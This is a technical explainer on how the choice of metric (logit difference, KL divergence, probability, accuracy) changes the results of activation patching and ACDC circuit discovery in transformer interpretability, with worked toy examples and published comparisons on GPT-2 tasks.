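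$$\text{Noising effect} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

$$\text{Denoising effect} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_k) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

where $p_k$ is the output distribution of the corrupted run. The second form is the one that Zhang and Nanda use.

KL divergence is the average drop in tokens' log probabilities relative to the clean run, weighted by each token's clean probability. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Because the weights come from the clean run, swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number.

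If $L$ stands for the logit difference of a run, the normalised denoising effect is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The fraction of the logit difference that a patch restores is negative for a component that pushes towards the wrong answer, and it exceeds 1 if the patch raises the logit difference above its value in the clean run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which studies patches along single directions inside an activation, instead reports the fraction of the clean logit difference that a patch removes.

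The order of averaging and dividing matters when the gap varies between prompts. Suppose a patch recovers 1.4 out of a gap of 7 on one prompt, and 0.2 out of a gap of 0.1 on another. The ratios are 20% and 200%, which average 110%. Averaging the logit differences first gives 0.8 out of 3.55, or about 23%. *A Implies B* calibrates its scores with logit differences averaged over its sample, usually 60 prompts, which keeps one prompt with a tiny gap from dominating.

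Some tasks have no single pair of answers to compare. For example, many endings are right when the model completes the dates of a war. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) give the usual metric for this task as probability difference, the total probability of the right endings minus the total probability of the rest. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also uses probability difference, except when the right and wrong answers are single tokens, where it uses logit difference. KL divergence needs no list of right and wrong answers, which Conmy and colleagues consider an advantage.

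### Three ablations on a four-token vocabulary

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four tokens, and on a clean IOI prompt their logits are 4 for "Mary", 1 for "John", 0 for "Alice" and 2 for "the". The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.831, 0.041, 0.015 and 0.112. Now ablate one of three heads:

- A *name mover*, whose removal lowers Mary's logit by 2.
- A *general name head*, which raises every name equally. Its removal lowers all three names by 2.
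- A *negative head*, whose removal raises Mary's logit by 1.

| Head removed | Change in logit difference | Change in P(Mary) | Change in log P(Mary) | KL from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | −2 | −0.43 | −0.73 | 0.39 |
| General name head | 0 | −0.35 | −0.54 | 0.32 |
| Negative head | +1 | +0.10 | +0.11 | 0.06 |

To check the KL column, write $\ell'_v$ for the logits after the ablation and use an identity that *DV-Lens* (2026) derives from the softmax formula:

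$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v)(\ell_v - \ell'_v) + \log\sum_v e^{\ell'_v} - \log\sum_v e^{\ell_v}$$

For the name mover, only Mary's logit changes, so the first sum is 0.83095 × 2 = 1.6619. The log of the summed exponentials falls from 4.1852 to 2.9176, so the KL divergence is 1.6619 + 2.9176 − 4.1852 = 0.3943.

The change in logit difference is largest in magnitude for the name mover, followed by the negative head, and is exactly zero for the general name head. On each of the other three measures, with the same heads and ablations, the name mover is still first, but the general name head is a fairly close second and the negative head is a distant third.

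Zhang and Nanda defend the logit difference by arguing that a head that boosts all names, though important, doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John, and so doesn't belong in the IOI circuit. That is right if the circuit is supposed to explain the choice between two names. But without the general name head, the four-token model is as likely to continue with "the" as with "Mary". A circuit that explains why the model outputs "Mary" would have to include that head, and the logit difference would miss it.

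The choice of metric matters most here with zero ablation or with corrupted prompts that change many things at once. If the corrupted prompt differs only slightly from the original and keeps names in the same positions, the general name head's output may not change, and then no metric will show the head's effect.

### Log odds and sums over components

As with "he" and "she" in the gender-bias study, the logit difference is the log odds between the two answers:

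$$\log\frac{q(r)}{q(w)} = \ell_r - \ell_w$$

A logit difference of 3 means that the model gives Mary about 20 times the probability of John, and the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small corresponds to about 35 times. The ratio doesn't depend on the two names' combined probability, so for a difference of 3 it is about 20 whether Mary has a probability of 80% or 0.8%. An intervention that adds the same amount to both logits doesn't change the ratio.

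The logit difference also comes close to being a sum over the model's components. The final residual stream is a sum of vectors $c_i$, one from each head and MLP layer plus the embeddings. Before the unembedding, the model subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and applies a learned scale and shift. If $s$ stays fixed, all of this is linear apart from a constant, so

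$$\ell_r - \ell_w = \frac{1}{s}\sum_i d \cdot c_i + b$$

Here $d$ is a fixed direction computed from the unembedding vectors of the two answers, the centring and the learned scale, and $b$ is a constant. Each term is one component's direct contribution, and reading off these terms is called *direct logit attribution*. Heimersheim and Nanda give this additivity as a reason to treat logits as the natural unit for a transformer.

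The sum covers only what a component writes directly towards the answer, so an S-inhibition head, which works by changing where the name movers attend, can have a small term and a large total effect. Removing a component also changes $s$, which rescales all the other terms. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, therefore gives logits only a "loosely causal interpretation", and only if the final normalisation is left out.

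Probability is not additive in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Suppose Mary's clean logit in the example were 8 instead of 4. Removing the name mover would still lower the logit difference by 2, but P(Mary) would fall by 0.02 instead of 0.43, and KL divergence would be 0.016 instead of 0.39. A head with the same effect on the logits can therefore score high on a prompt where the model is unsure and near zero on one where it is confident. An average over prompts gives most of the weight to the unsure cases.

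### What the KL divergence is made of

To relate KL divergence to logit difference, we can split the prediction into two steps. The first determines whether the output is one of the two answers or some other token, and the second determines which token within that group. Let $m = p(r) + p(w)$ be the clean probability that the output is one of the two answers, and $m'$ the same probability after the intervention. Let $L$ and $L'$ be the logit differences before and after, and $\sigma(L) = 1/(1 + e^{-L})$ the probability of the right answer given that the output is one of the two.

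Then $p(r) = m\,\sigma(L)$ and $q(r) = m'\sigma(L')$, so

$$\log\frac{p(r)}{q(r)} = \log\frac{m}{m'} + \log\frac{\sigma(L)}{\sigma(L')}$$

The other tokens split in the same way. Averaging over all tokens with their clean probabilities gives three terms (the chain rule for KL divergence):

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = T_{\text{mass}} + T_{\text{odds}} + T_{\text{rest}}$$

$$T_{\text{mass}} = m\log\frac{m}{m'} + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-m'}$$

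$$T_{\text{odds}} = m\left[\sigma(L)\log\frac{\sigma(L)}{\sigma(L')} + \sigma(-L)\log\frac{\sigma(-L)}{\sigma(-L')}\right]$$

$$T_{\text{rest}} = (1-m)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{rest}} \,\Vert\, q_{\text{rest}})$$

In the last line, $p_{\text{rest}}$ and $q_{\text{rest}}$ are the distributions over the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. The formula comes from *knowledge distillation*, in which a small network is trained to reproduce the output distribution of a larger one. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022) separated the right answer from everything else, and *Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (Zheng and Cheng, 2025) extended the split to any chosen set of answers.

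For the three ablations, the terms are:

| Head removed | Mass on the two answers | Odds between them | Other tokens | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 0.246 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.394 |
| General name head | 0.300 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.317 |
| Negative head | 0.041 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.056 |

Only the odds term depends on the logit difference, and it makes up 38% of the name mover's score. The rest arises because a lower logit for "Mary" also shifts probability to "Alice" and "the". For the general name head, the odds term is zero because the logit difference hasn't changed. The head's small third term appears because the probability of "Alice" fell relative to that of "the".

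KL divergence multiplies the odds term by $m$, the combined clean probability of the two names, so it can be small despite a large change in the behaviour under study when that behaviour concerns unlikely tokens. In the example $m$ is 87%, and completely reversing the preference, from a logit difference of 3 to −3, contributes 2.37 nats. If $m$ were 1%, the same reversal would contribute 0.03 nats. The other-tokens term is weighted by $1-m$, so it counts for little when the model is confident in one of the two names. GPT-2 small is often less confident than that on IOI. The right name had a mean probability of 49%, which leaves about half of the weight for tokens that the logit difference excludes.

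### Small changes have very small KL divergences

Let $\Delta_v = \ell'_v - \ell_v$ be the change in each logit. The identity used above can be rearranged to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \log\sum_v p(v)\,e^{\Delta_v} - \sum_v p(v)\Delta_v$$

For small changes, the first term is approximately the mean of the $\Delta_v$ plus half their variance, using the clean probabilities as weights. The second term cancels the mean, leaving

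$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)\Delta$$

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the matrix form for small interventions on a model's activations, and *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) shows that this form equals the variance of the logit changes. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is correctly zero, because such a shift leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

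The logit difference is linear in the $\Delta_v$, so halving the change in the logits halves the effect. KL divergence is roughly quadratic near the clean output, so halving the change there gives about a quarter of the effect. If removing the name mover lowered Mary's logit by 1 instead of 2, KL would fall from 0.39 to 0.09. That is slightly less than a quarter because the quadratic approximation, half the variance, is inaccurate for a change of 2. It gives 0.28, while the true value is 0.39.

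Weak components therefore look much weaker under KL than under logit difference. Removing a head a tenth as strong as the name mover lowers Mary's logit by 0.2 and gives a KL of 0.003, less than a hundredth of the name mover's. If many weak heads share a job, a KL cut-off can discard every one of them, even though removing them all would do serious damage. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) finds that scores for single connections can be small enough for rounding errors to matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) derives that the slope of KL is exactly zero at the clean output for ablations in transformer circuits. This causes trouble for methods that estimate effects from gradients.

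KL effects aren't additive either, even when components act independently on the logits. If two heads each add 1 to Mary's logit, removing either one gives a KL of 0.09, but removing both gives 0.39, over twice the sum of the separate effects. A researcher could mistake this for synergy, as with the ratio scale in the gender-bias study. If one head adds 1 to Mary's logit and another subtracts 1, removing either gives a positive KL, but removing both gives a KL of zero.

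### When KL divergence has a sign

In a noising experiment, KL divergence is positive whichever way the output moves. The negative head scores 0.06 even though removing it makes the right answer more likely, so the score alone doesn't distinguish it from a weak name mover. Ignoring direction can be useful when a circuit leaves out the negative heads and overshoots the full model's logit difference, because KL divergence penalises the excess as it would a shortfall. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this as the reason Conmy and colleagues proposed the metric, but they add that it also tracks variation the researcher may not care about.

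The denoising form is a difference of two KL values, so it can be positive or negative. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, so that its logits are 1 for "Mary" and 4 for "John", with the others unchanged. The corrupted run's KL divergence from the clean run is 2.37. A patch that raises Mary's logit by 1 reduces this to 1.61, an effect of +0.76. A patch that lowers Mary's logit by 1 increases it to 3.17, an effect of −0.80. The two effects are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, much as they would be with logit difference.

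This happens because the corrupted run doesn't start at the minimum of the divergence. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a linear term remains whenever the reference distribution differs from the starting one. The slope of that term for each token is its starting probability minus its reference probability. For "Mary", this is 0.041 − 0.831 = −0.79, so raising its logit by 1 lowers the divergence by about 0.79.

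The sign of the KL score shows whether a patch brought the whole distribution closer to the clean one, which needn't mean that it favoured the right name. If the corrupted prompt had also changed the logit of "the", a patch that repaired only that logit would score above zero. Under KL, the effect of a patch starts out quadratic in noising and roughly linear in denoising. A component that scores high in denoising and low in noising may therefore be one input of an OR gate, or it may be a weak component whose noising score is low because small effects are squared. Repeating both runs with logit difference would help to tell which.

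### Wrong answers, floors and thresholds

The logit difference depends on the wrong answer chosen for comparison. With "the" in place of "John", removing the general name head lowers the difference by 2 rather than leaving it unchanged, the same drop as from removing the name mover. Anything that affects all names equally, as this head does, cancels out only when both answers are names.

The logit difference can also fall either because Mary's logit falls or because John's rises. If an ablation raises John's logit by 2 and leaves Mary's unchanged, the logit difference changes by −2, as it does for the name mover, but P(Mary) falls by only 0.17 and KL is 0.15, less than half the name mover's score. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can produce false positives in denoising. John's logit is higher than Mary's in the corrupted run, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions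 will lower John's logit relative to the rest. Flattening them completely would bring the logit difference in the example from −3 to 0, a normalised recovery of 50%. P(Mary) would then be 0.00002 in GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits or log probabilities of the two answers separately.

Probability can't fall below zero, which limits how negative a denoising effect can be. In the corrupted run above, P(Mary) is 0.041, so no patch can score below −0.041, while a helpful one could score as high as +0.96. If the corruption brings P(Mary) close to zero, patching in a component that works against the right answer can barely lower it further, and Zhang and Nanda found that this can hide negative heads completely. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* makes a related point in favour of logits, but also lists advantages of probabilities over logits.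 Probabilities relate the answer to the rest of the vocabulary, allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, and separate a change specific to the answer from one that affects all tokens.

Log probability has no lower bound, so it can reflect a strong push against the right answer, but it can't exceed 0. In the clean run log P(Mary) is −0.19, so no intervention can raise it by more than 0.19. Raising Mary's logit by 1 adds 0.11, and raising it by another 1 adds only 0.05. Log probability also doesn't distinguish a component that promotes "Mary" from one that suppresses "the".

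Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes. Removing the name mover leaves "Mary" and "the" tied at 2. Had Mary's logit fallen by 1.9, accuracy would have stayed at 1, and had it fallen by 2.1, accuracy would have dropped to 0. Suppose instead that three heads each contribute 0.8 to Mary's logit. Removing one or two of them leaves accuracy at 1, and removing all three brings it to 0. All three heads seem irrelevant when tested one at a time, and a researcher who removes them in sequence would attribute the whole effect to the last one. If accuracy only requires that "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", none of the three ablations in the original example changes it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports both a logit-based score and the fraction of predictions that a patch flips, with the score as its preferred measure of how well the patch worked. Heimersheim and Nanda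 consider accuracy better suited to checking a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

Another metric takes little extra compute once the model has run, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several, and trust the logit difference most where the results disagree. Disagreements can also help explain what a head does. If removing a head lowers P(Mary) but leaves the logit difference unchanged, the head affects both names equally, and the odds of "Mary" against "the" will show whether it promotes names in general.

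## What changes when only the metric changes

Zhang and Nanda tested the effect of the metric by keeping the patch fixed and comparing the heads that three metrics picked out. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they put the head's clean output, at every token position, into a corrupted run. They measured the effect by logit difference, KL divergence from the clean run, and the probability of the right name, and averaged each measure over 500 IOI prompts. To avoid judging plots by eye, they counted a head as *detected* if its effect was two standard deviations away from the mean over all heads.

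### Negative heads and the floor at zero

This test used two kinds of token swap. One changes the repeated name, so the second "John" becomes "Mary". The other keeps the second "John" and replaces the two earlier names with unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Names changed | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second "John" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
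| The second "John" | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| The second "John" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| The first "John" and "Mary" | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| The first "John" and "Mary" | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
| The first "John" and "Mary" | Probability | 9.9 | None |

Every head in the table belongs to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found. When only the second "John" changes, the three metrics agree on an induction head, three S-inhibition heads and a name mover, and differ only on the negative head 11.10.

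This happens because the model gives the original answer, "Mary", an average probability of 0.03 in that corrupted run. A patch can't bring a probability below zero, so no head can score below −0.03. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so to be detected, a harmful head had to score below 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027, which meant removing about nine-tenths of the remaining probability. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it wasn't detected even though it removed nearly three-quarters.

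A helpful head can reach its cut-off much more easily. The cut-off is 0.033, so the head must raise the probability from 0.03 to about 0.063. If a head changes only Mary's logit, this takes an increase of roughly 0.8, whereas a harmful head must lower the same logit by roughly 2.3.

The miss is partly due to the detection rule, since head 11.10 lies 1.7 standard deviations below the mean and a slightly looser rule would have detected it. But Zhang and Nanda also replaced all three names with unrelated ones, and in that test the cut-off hardly matters. The probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, so a negative head could hardly lower it further. Probability then detected neither negative head, while logit difference still detected both. When they used noise on the second "John" instead of a token swap, the original answer still had a probability of 0.13, and probability detected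 both heads.

### Name movers that probability misses

When the first two names change, the S-inhibition heads no longer show up under any metric, probably because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted sentence. These heads influence where the name movers attend, which can't help if the right name isn't there to copy. The name movers' clean outputs already contain "Mary", so patching those outputs in still works.

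Yet probability detects only one of the three name movers. The floor can't explain this, because these heads raise the probability. A more likely cause is that a probability near zero grows roughly exponentially with the logit. Suppose "Mary" starts at a probability of 0.0005, one head raises its logit by 3, two heads raise it by 1 each, and the other 141 heads do nothing. On the logit scale, the cut-off of two standard deviations above the mean is 0.58, so all three heads pass. The same heads raise the probability by 0.0095, 0.0009 and 0.0009, which puts the cut-off at about 0.0017, so only the strongest head passes. Its effect is three times that of each of the other two in logits but eleven times in probability, and this large score also inflates the standard deviation.

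Zhang and Nanda report that KL divergence detected both negative heads when the second "John" changed but missed them when the first two names changed. They don't explain the difference. There is no floor here, since KL divergence can grow without limit as a patch pushes the output away from the clean run. The detection rule may again have contributed, because high scores from helpful heads push the threshold for harmful heads further below zero. If three of the 144 heads score 1 and the rest score about 0, a harmful head has to score below −0.26 to count. KL divergence takes the whole distribution into account, but it still can't be relied on to reveal negative heads.

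The choice of prompt mattered at least as much as the choice of metric. With logit difference as the metric for both swaps, only heads 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 appear in both lists. Even combined, the two lists contain only nine of the circuit's 26 heads. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit requires path patching and extensive manual inspection.

### Comparing dates and completing docstrings

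Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on two other tasks. One, known as "greater-than", is to complete the dates of a war. They used 300 prompts and corrupted them by changing a starting year such as 1745 to 1701.

The other task uses a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. The model reads the first line of a Python function, followed by a docstring (a description of the function) that covers its arguments one by one. It has to write the name of the next argument, which it can copy from the function's first line, and it gets this right 56% of the time. In the corrupted version, a random word replaces the argument's name in that first line. The researchers patched each head at each token position separately, over 200 examples.

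| Task | Logit difference | KL divergence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, and 10.7 as harmful | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Docstring, at the argument's name | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5 | None | None |
| Docstring, at the last token | 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 |

Probability gives the shortest list of heads on both tasks. On greater-than, it leaves out head 6.9, one of the four known from earlier studies. On docstrings, it keeps only 3.0 and 3.6, the two heads that earlier work identified as moving the argument's name to the end of the prompt. Someone who used only probability there would find the last step of the computation but miss every head that acts on the name where it first appears.

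A metric that identifies more heads isn't necessarily better. On the greater-than task, the helpful heads under KL divergence are exactly the four found in earlier studies, while logit difference adds head 10.4. Zhang and Nanda weren't trying to reproduce the full circuits, so their experiment can't show whether the additional heads are part of the mechanism or false positives.

The greater-than metric also differs from an ordinary logit difference because it sums the logits of all the years above the starting year and subtracts the logits of all the years below it. For 1745, there are 54 two-digit endings above and 45 below, so a head that raises all of their logits by 0.1 changes the score by 0.9. This effect would cancel in a logit difference between two answers, but here it cancels only on average, if the starting years are spread evenly around 50. The sum also gives "99" as much weight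 as "46", regardless of the probability the model assigns to each, whereas KL divergence and probability give likely endings more weight.

When noise replaced the token swap on this task, head 6.1 was helpful under probability and KL divergence but harmful under logit difference.

### Where in the sentence a fact is recalled

The metric can also change which words in a prompt seem to matter. Meng and colleagues had concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact mainly at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLP layers at every token position, using their 145 pairs of facts. They added the effects over all layers and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens.

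With token swaps, the ratio of the last token's summed effects to the middle tokens' was 4.33 under probability and 1.22 under logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 under probability and 0.77 under logit difference. The last token therefore clearly dominates only with token swaps under probability, while the middle tokens have the larger sum with noise under logit difference. Probability also favored the last token with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

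Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability makes patching plots too sharp, because it exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses them elsewhere. That would fit these results. If patches at the last token have somewhat larger effects on the logits, probability can turn a moderate difference into a large one. The results still support a role for the last token, but the claim that recall is concentrated there depends much more on the metric, and a plot of probability alone would not show that dependence.

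### Dividing by a very small probability

The sharpest peaks in Zhang and Nanda's experiments came from a metric that Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan devised in 2023 for arithmetic. Let $r$ be the right answer to the clean problem and $r'$ the right answer to the corrupted one. Write $P_*$ for a probability in the corrupted run and $P_{\text{pt}}$ for a probability in the patched run. The metric is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{\text{pt}}(r) - P_*(r)}{P_*(r)} + \frac{P_*(r') - P_{\text{pt}}(r')}{P_{\text{pt}}(r')}\right]$$

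This metric rises when a patch makes the clean answer more likely and the corrupted answer less likely, with each measured as a proportional change. Zhang and Nanda applied it to addition, subtraction and multiplication in GPT-J, patching one MLP layer at a time at the last token. They corrupted the prompts with token swaps, replacing the two numbers in each problem with random ones. They found an extremely pronounced peak, similar to the one in the original study, and traced it to the first denominator in the metric.

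Suppose that, after a token swap, the model gives the clean answer a probability of 0.0001, and a patch raises this by 0.02. The first term is then 0.02/0.0001 = 200. If the probability of the corrupted answer falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the second term is only 0.02, so the score is about 100. If noise had instead left the clean answer with a probability of 0.05, the same gain would make the first term 0.4, which is 500 times smaller.

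On any one prompt, the first denominator is the same for every layer, so dividing by it scales the differences between layers without changing their order. The peak can therefore be in the right place even though its height means little. When the results are averaged over prompts, a prompt that starts at 0.0001 counts a hundred times as much as one that starts at 0.01 for the same gain in probability, so a few prompts can determine the whole plot. The proportional effects in Vig and colleagues' gender-bias study have the same weakness, because they divide by a ratio that can be close to zero.

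### Graded and pass/fail scores

Heimersheim and Nanda compare several metrics on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 medium. The rank of "Paris" among all tokens, ordered by logit, changes abruptly around layer 15, where "Paris" becomes the second choice and then the first. Rank is insensitive to everything else. The probability of "Paris" jumps around layer 17, although the logit difference increases only modestly there. After that, probability and log probability level off because the model is already nearly certain. Someone looking for the decisive layer could choose 15 or 17 depending on the metric, but the logit difference suggests that many layers contribute.

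A similar gap arises when a patch is supposed to switch the model from one answer to another. In a choice between two names, the prediction flips only if the patch removes more than 100% of the logit difference on that prompt. A patch that removes 90% on every prompt has a large effect but flips no predictions. When the logit difference varies between prompts, a patch can flip some predictions while removing much less of the total. If the difference is 1 on one prompt and 6 on another, a patch that lowers both by 2 removes 57% of the total and flips half of the predictions. The fraction of predictions flipped is useful for showing that a patch controls the model's behaviour, but it is a poor way to compare patches with partial effects. This supports the preference for the logit-based score in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

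For the same reason, Heimersheim and Nanda think the metric matters most in exploration, when a researcher patches components one at a time and has to credit those that contribute only part of the effect. They expect all metrics to agree when a researcher checks a finished circuit. For exploration, they recommend including at least one metric that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. For convenience, they suggest keeping the results in one large table, with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each metric.

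This expectation seems too optimistic. A circuit without the general name head from the four-token example would pass a test based on logit difference but fail one based on probability or KL divergence. The metrics would agree only if the circuit reproduced everything about the output that any of them measures, and most circuits are meant to explain less than that.

### Larger models and open-ended answers

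Some questions about large models have no pair of answers to compare. If a model is told to reply entirely in capital letters, many first words are acceptable, and the instruction has to affect the whole reply. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore relied mainly on an internal score. Heimersheim and Nanda had also suggested internal quantities as metrics, such as a name mover's attention to the indirect object.

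Sun and colleagues studied Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version with the same architecture. They replaced weights or activations in the base version with those of the tuned version, one head or neuron at a time, and measured how much of the tuned version's behaviour this restored.

For components in later layers, they compared two metrics. One was KL divergence from the trained version's next-token distribution. If $K_{\text{base}}$ is the base version's divergence and $K_{\text{patched}}$ is the divergence after the patch, the normalised score on one example is

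$$\frac{K_{\text{base}} - K_{\text{patched}}}{K_{\text{base}}}$$

A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the trained version's distribution. The other metric was the similarity between the final residual-stream vector and a direction that represents the instruction. This direction was the average difference between the trained version's activations on prompts with and without the instruction.

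Sun and colleagues describe the patterns as "qualitatively similar", which is encouraging but weaker than finding that both metrics select the same components. Some agreement was also likely from the start, because both metrics depend on the final residual-stream vector, from which the model computes its logits. The KL score here also behaves like a denoising score, and KL divergence tracks the logits more closely in denoising than in noising. Changing the intervention had a more visible effect. When Sun and colleagues asked for capital letters and used an internal score throughout, replacing activations pointed mostly to heads in the middle layers, replacing weights pointed more to neurons in early layers, and the top-ranked components overlapped little.

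The agreement between KL divergence and logit difference in Zhang and Nanda's results is similarly limited, because they only patched clean activations into corrupted runs and left the reverse, noising, to future work. In noising, KL divergence ignores the direction of an effect and shrinks small effects, so the two metrics could disagree much more about negative heads and heads with weak effects.

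The particular lists of heads from GPT-2 small don't show which heads matter in a larger model. The detection rule also works differently there. If one head scores 1 and all the others score close to 0, the cut-off is 0.17 in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, but 0.06 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. A weak head is therefore easier to detect beside a strong one in the larger model.

The problem with probability carries over to other models because it comes from the softmax rather than from anything specific to GPT-2. It may well be worse in more capable models. A model that is nearly certain of its answer to both prompts would give the original answer far less than the 3% probability it keeps in GPT-2 small after the second "John" changes.

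## Searching for a whole circuit with logit difference and with KL divergence

The scores so far each measure one component in an otherwise intact model. A search for a whole circuit runs thousands of these tests in a row, and each connection it removes changes the model used in the next test. If the metric gives a misleading score for one connection early on, later tests can go wrong too.

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to automate work that researchers had been doing by hand. A researcher still has to choose the prompts, the metric and how finely to divide the model. ACDC then runs many patching experiments to remove the parts of the model that the behaviour doesn't need. Its default metric is KL divergence, but the team also ran it with the metric that earlier researchers had used for each task, so the results can be compared directly.

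### How ACDC prunes the graph

ACDC removes edges rather than whole components. Removing the edge from A to B gives B the corrupted version of A's output, while every other component still reads the normal one. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges when each head's queries, keys and values count as separate nodes.

The search goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all the activations. Take the full graph as the current circuit.
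2. Put the nodes in order from the output back to the input, and start with the output.
3. Pick an edge into the current node, beginning with those from the latest layers. Replace what it carries with the stored corrupted value, leave all earlier removals in place, and run the clean prompts.
4. Compare the metric before and after this removal. If it has worsened by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
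5. Test the other edges into the node in the same way, then move on to the next node.

Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same circuit without the edge under test. With KL divergence, averaged over the prompts, ACDC removes the edge if

$$\mathrm{KL}(G \,\Vert\, H_{\text{new}}) - \mathrm{KL}(G \,\Vert\, H) < \tau$$

For any other metric $F$ that is lower for better circuits, such as the negative of the logit difference, the rule is

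$$F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(H) < \tau$$

Conmy and colleagues print this general rule with the two terms on the left swapped. This is apparently a mistake, because the swapped version contradicts their own rule for KL divergence. As printed, the rule would discard every edge whose removal did damage, no matter how much.

The threshold limits how much each removal can worsen the metric, but not how much all the removals worsen it together. In one run on the docstring task with $\tau = 0.005$, the finished circuit had a KL divergence of 0.33 from the model, 66 times the threshold. The threshold is also in the units of the metric, so a threshold of 0.05 nats of KL divergence is not equivalent to a threshold of 0.05 in logit difference. Comparing two metrics fairly requires running the search at many thresholds for each.

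### Two searches over the same three heads

The model with a four-token vocabulary shows how the two rules can give different results. It has a name mover, a general name head and a negative head, and its logit difference is 3. Suppose each head has a single edge, directly to the output, and the heads' effects on the logits add up. The search tests the negative head first, because in GPT-2 small the negative name movers are in the last two layers. The thresholds are 0.1 for KL divergence and 0.5 for logit difference.

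| Edge tested | KL divergence before and after removal | Decision | Logit difference before and after removal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | 0 → 0.056 | Remove | 3 → 4 | Remove |
| Name mover | 0.056 → 0.086 | Remove | 4 → 2 | Keep |
| General name head | 0.086 → 0.783 | Keep | 4 → 4 | Remove |

The search with KL divergence ends with only the general name head, and the search with logit difference ends with only the name mover. The logit difference result follows directly from the heads' effects on that metric.

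The first result is stranger, because removing the name mover from the intact model raises the KL divergence by 0.39, almost four times the threshold. But once the negative head is removed, Mary's logit is 1 too high, and removing the name mover as well makes it 1 too low. The KL divergence from the original output is about the same in both cases, so the search removes the name mover. If it had tested the name mover first and the negative head second, it would have kept the name mover and removed the other two. With a threshold of 0.05, it would have kept all three.

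The two one-head circuits contain different heads but are about equally close to the model, with KL divergences of 0.086 and 0.090.

The order of testing also affects the results of real searches. On a task about repeated phrases, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they tested each layer's heads in increasing rather than decreasing order of index. They also built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, and ACDC kept only the head it tested last.

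### Agreement with the human-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues evaluated the search as a classifier of edges. Each threshold gives a circuit, which contains some fraction of the edges in the human-found circuit and some fraction of all other edges. Plotting the first fraction against the second for many thresholds gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises how well the search agrees with the human-found circuit. An area of 1 means that some threshold recovers the human-found circuit exactly.

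"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with head importance scoring, an older pruning method that uses a gradient to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The task metric is the logit difference for the docstring and IOI tasks, and the probability difference for the greater-than task.

| Task | Replacement value | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | Importance scoring, KL | Importance scoring, task metric |
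|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | Corrupted | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.805 | 0.821 |
| Greater-than | Corrupted | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Corrupted | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Docstring | Zero | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.805 | 0.821 |
| Greater-than | Zero | 0.701 | 0.491 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Zero | 0.539 | 0.447 | 0.792 | 0.836 |

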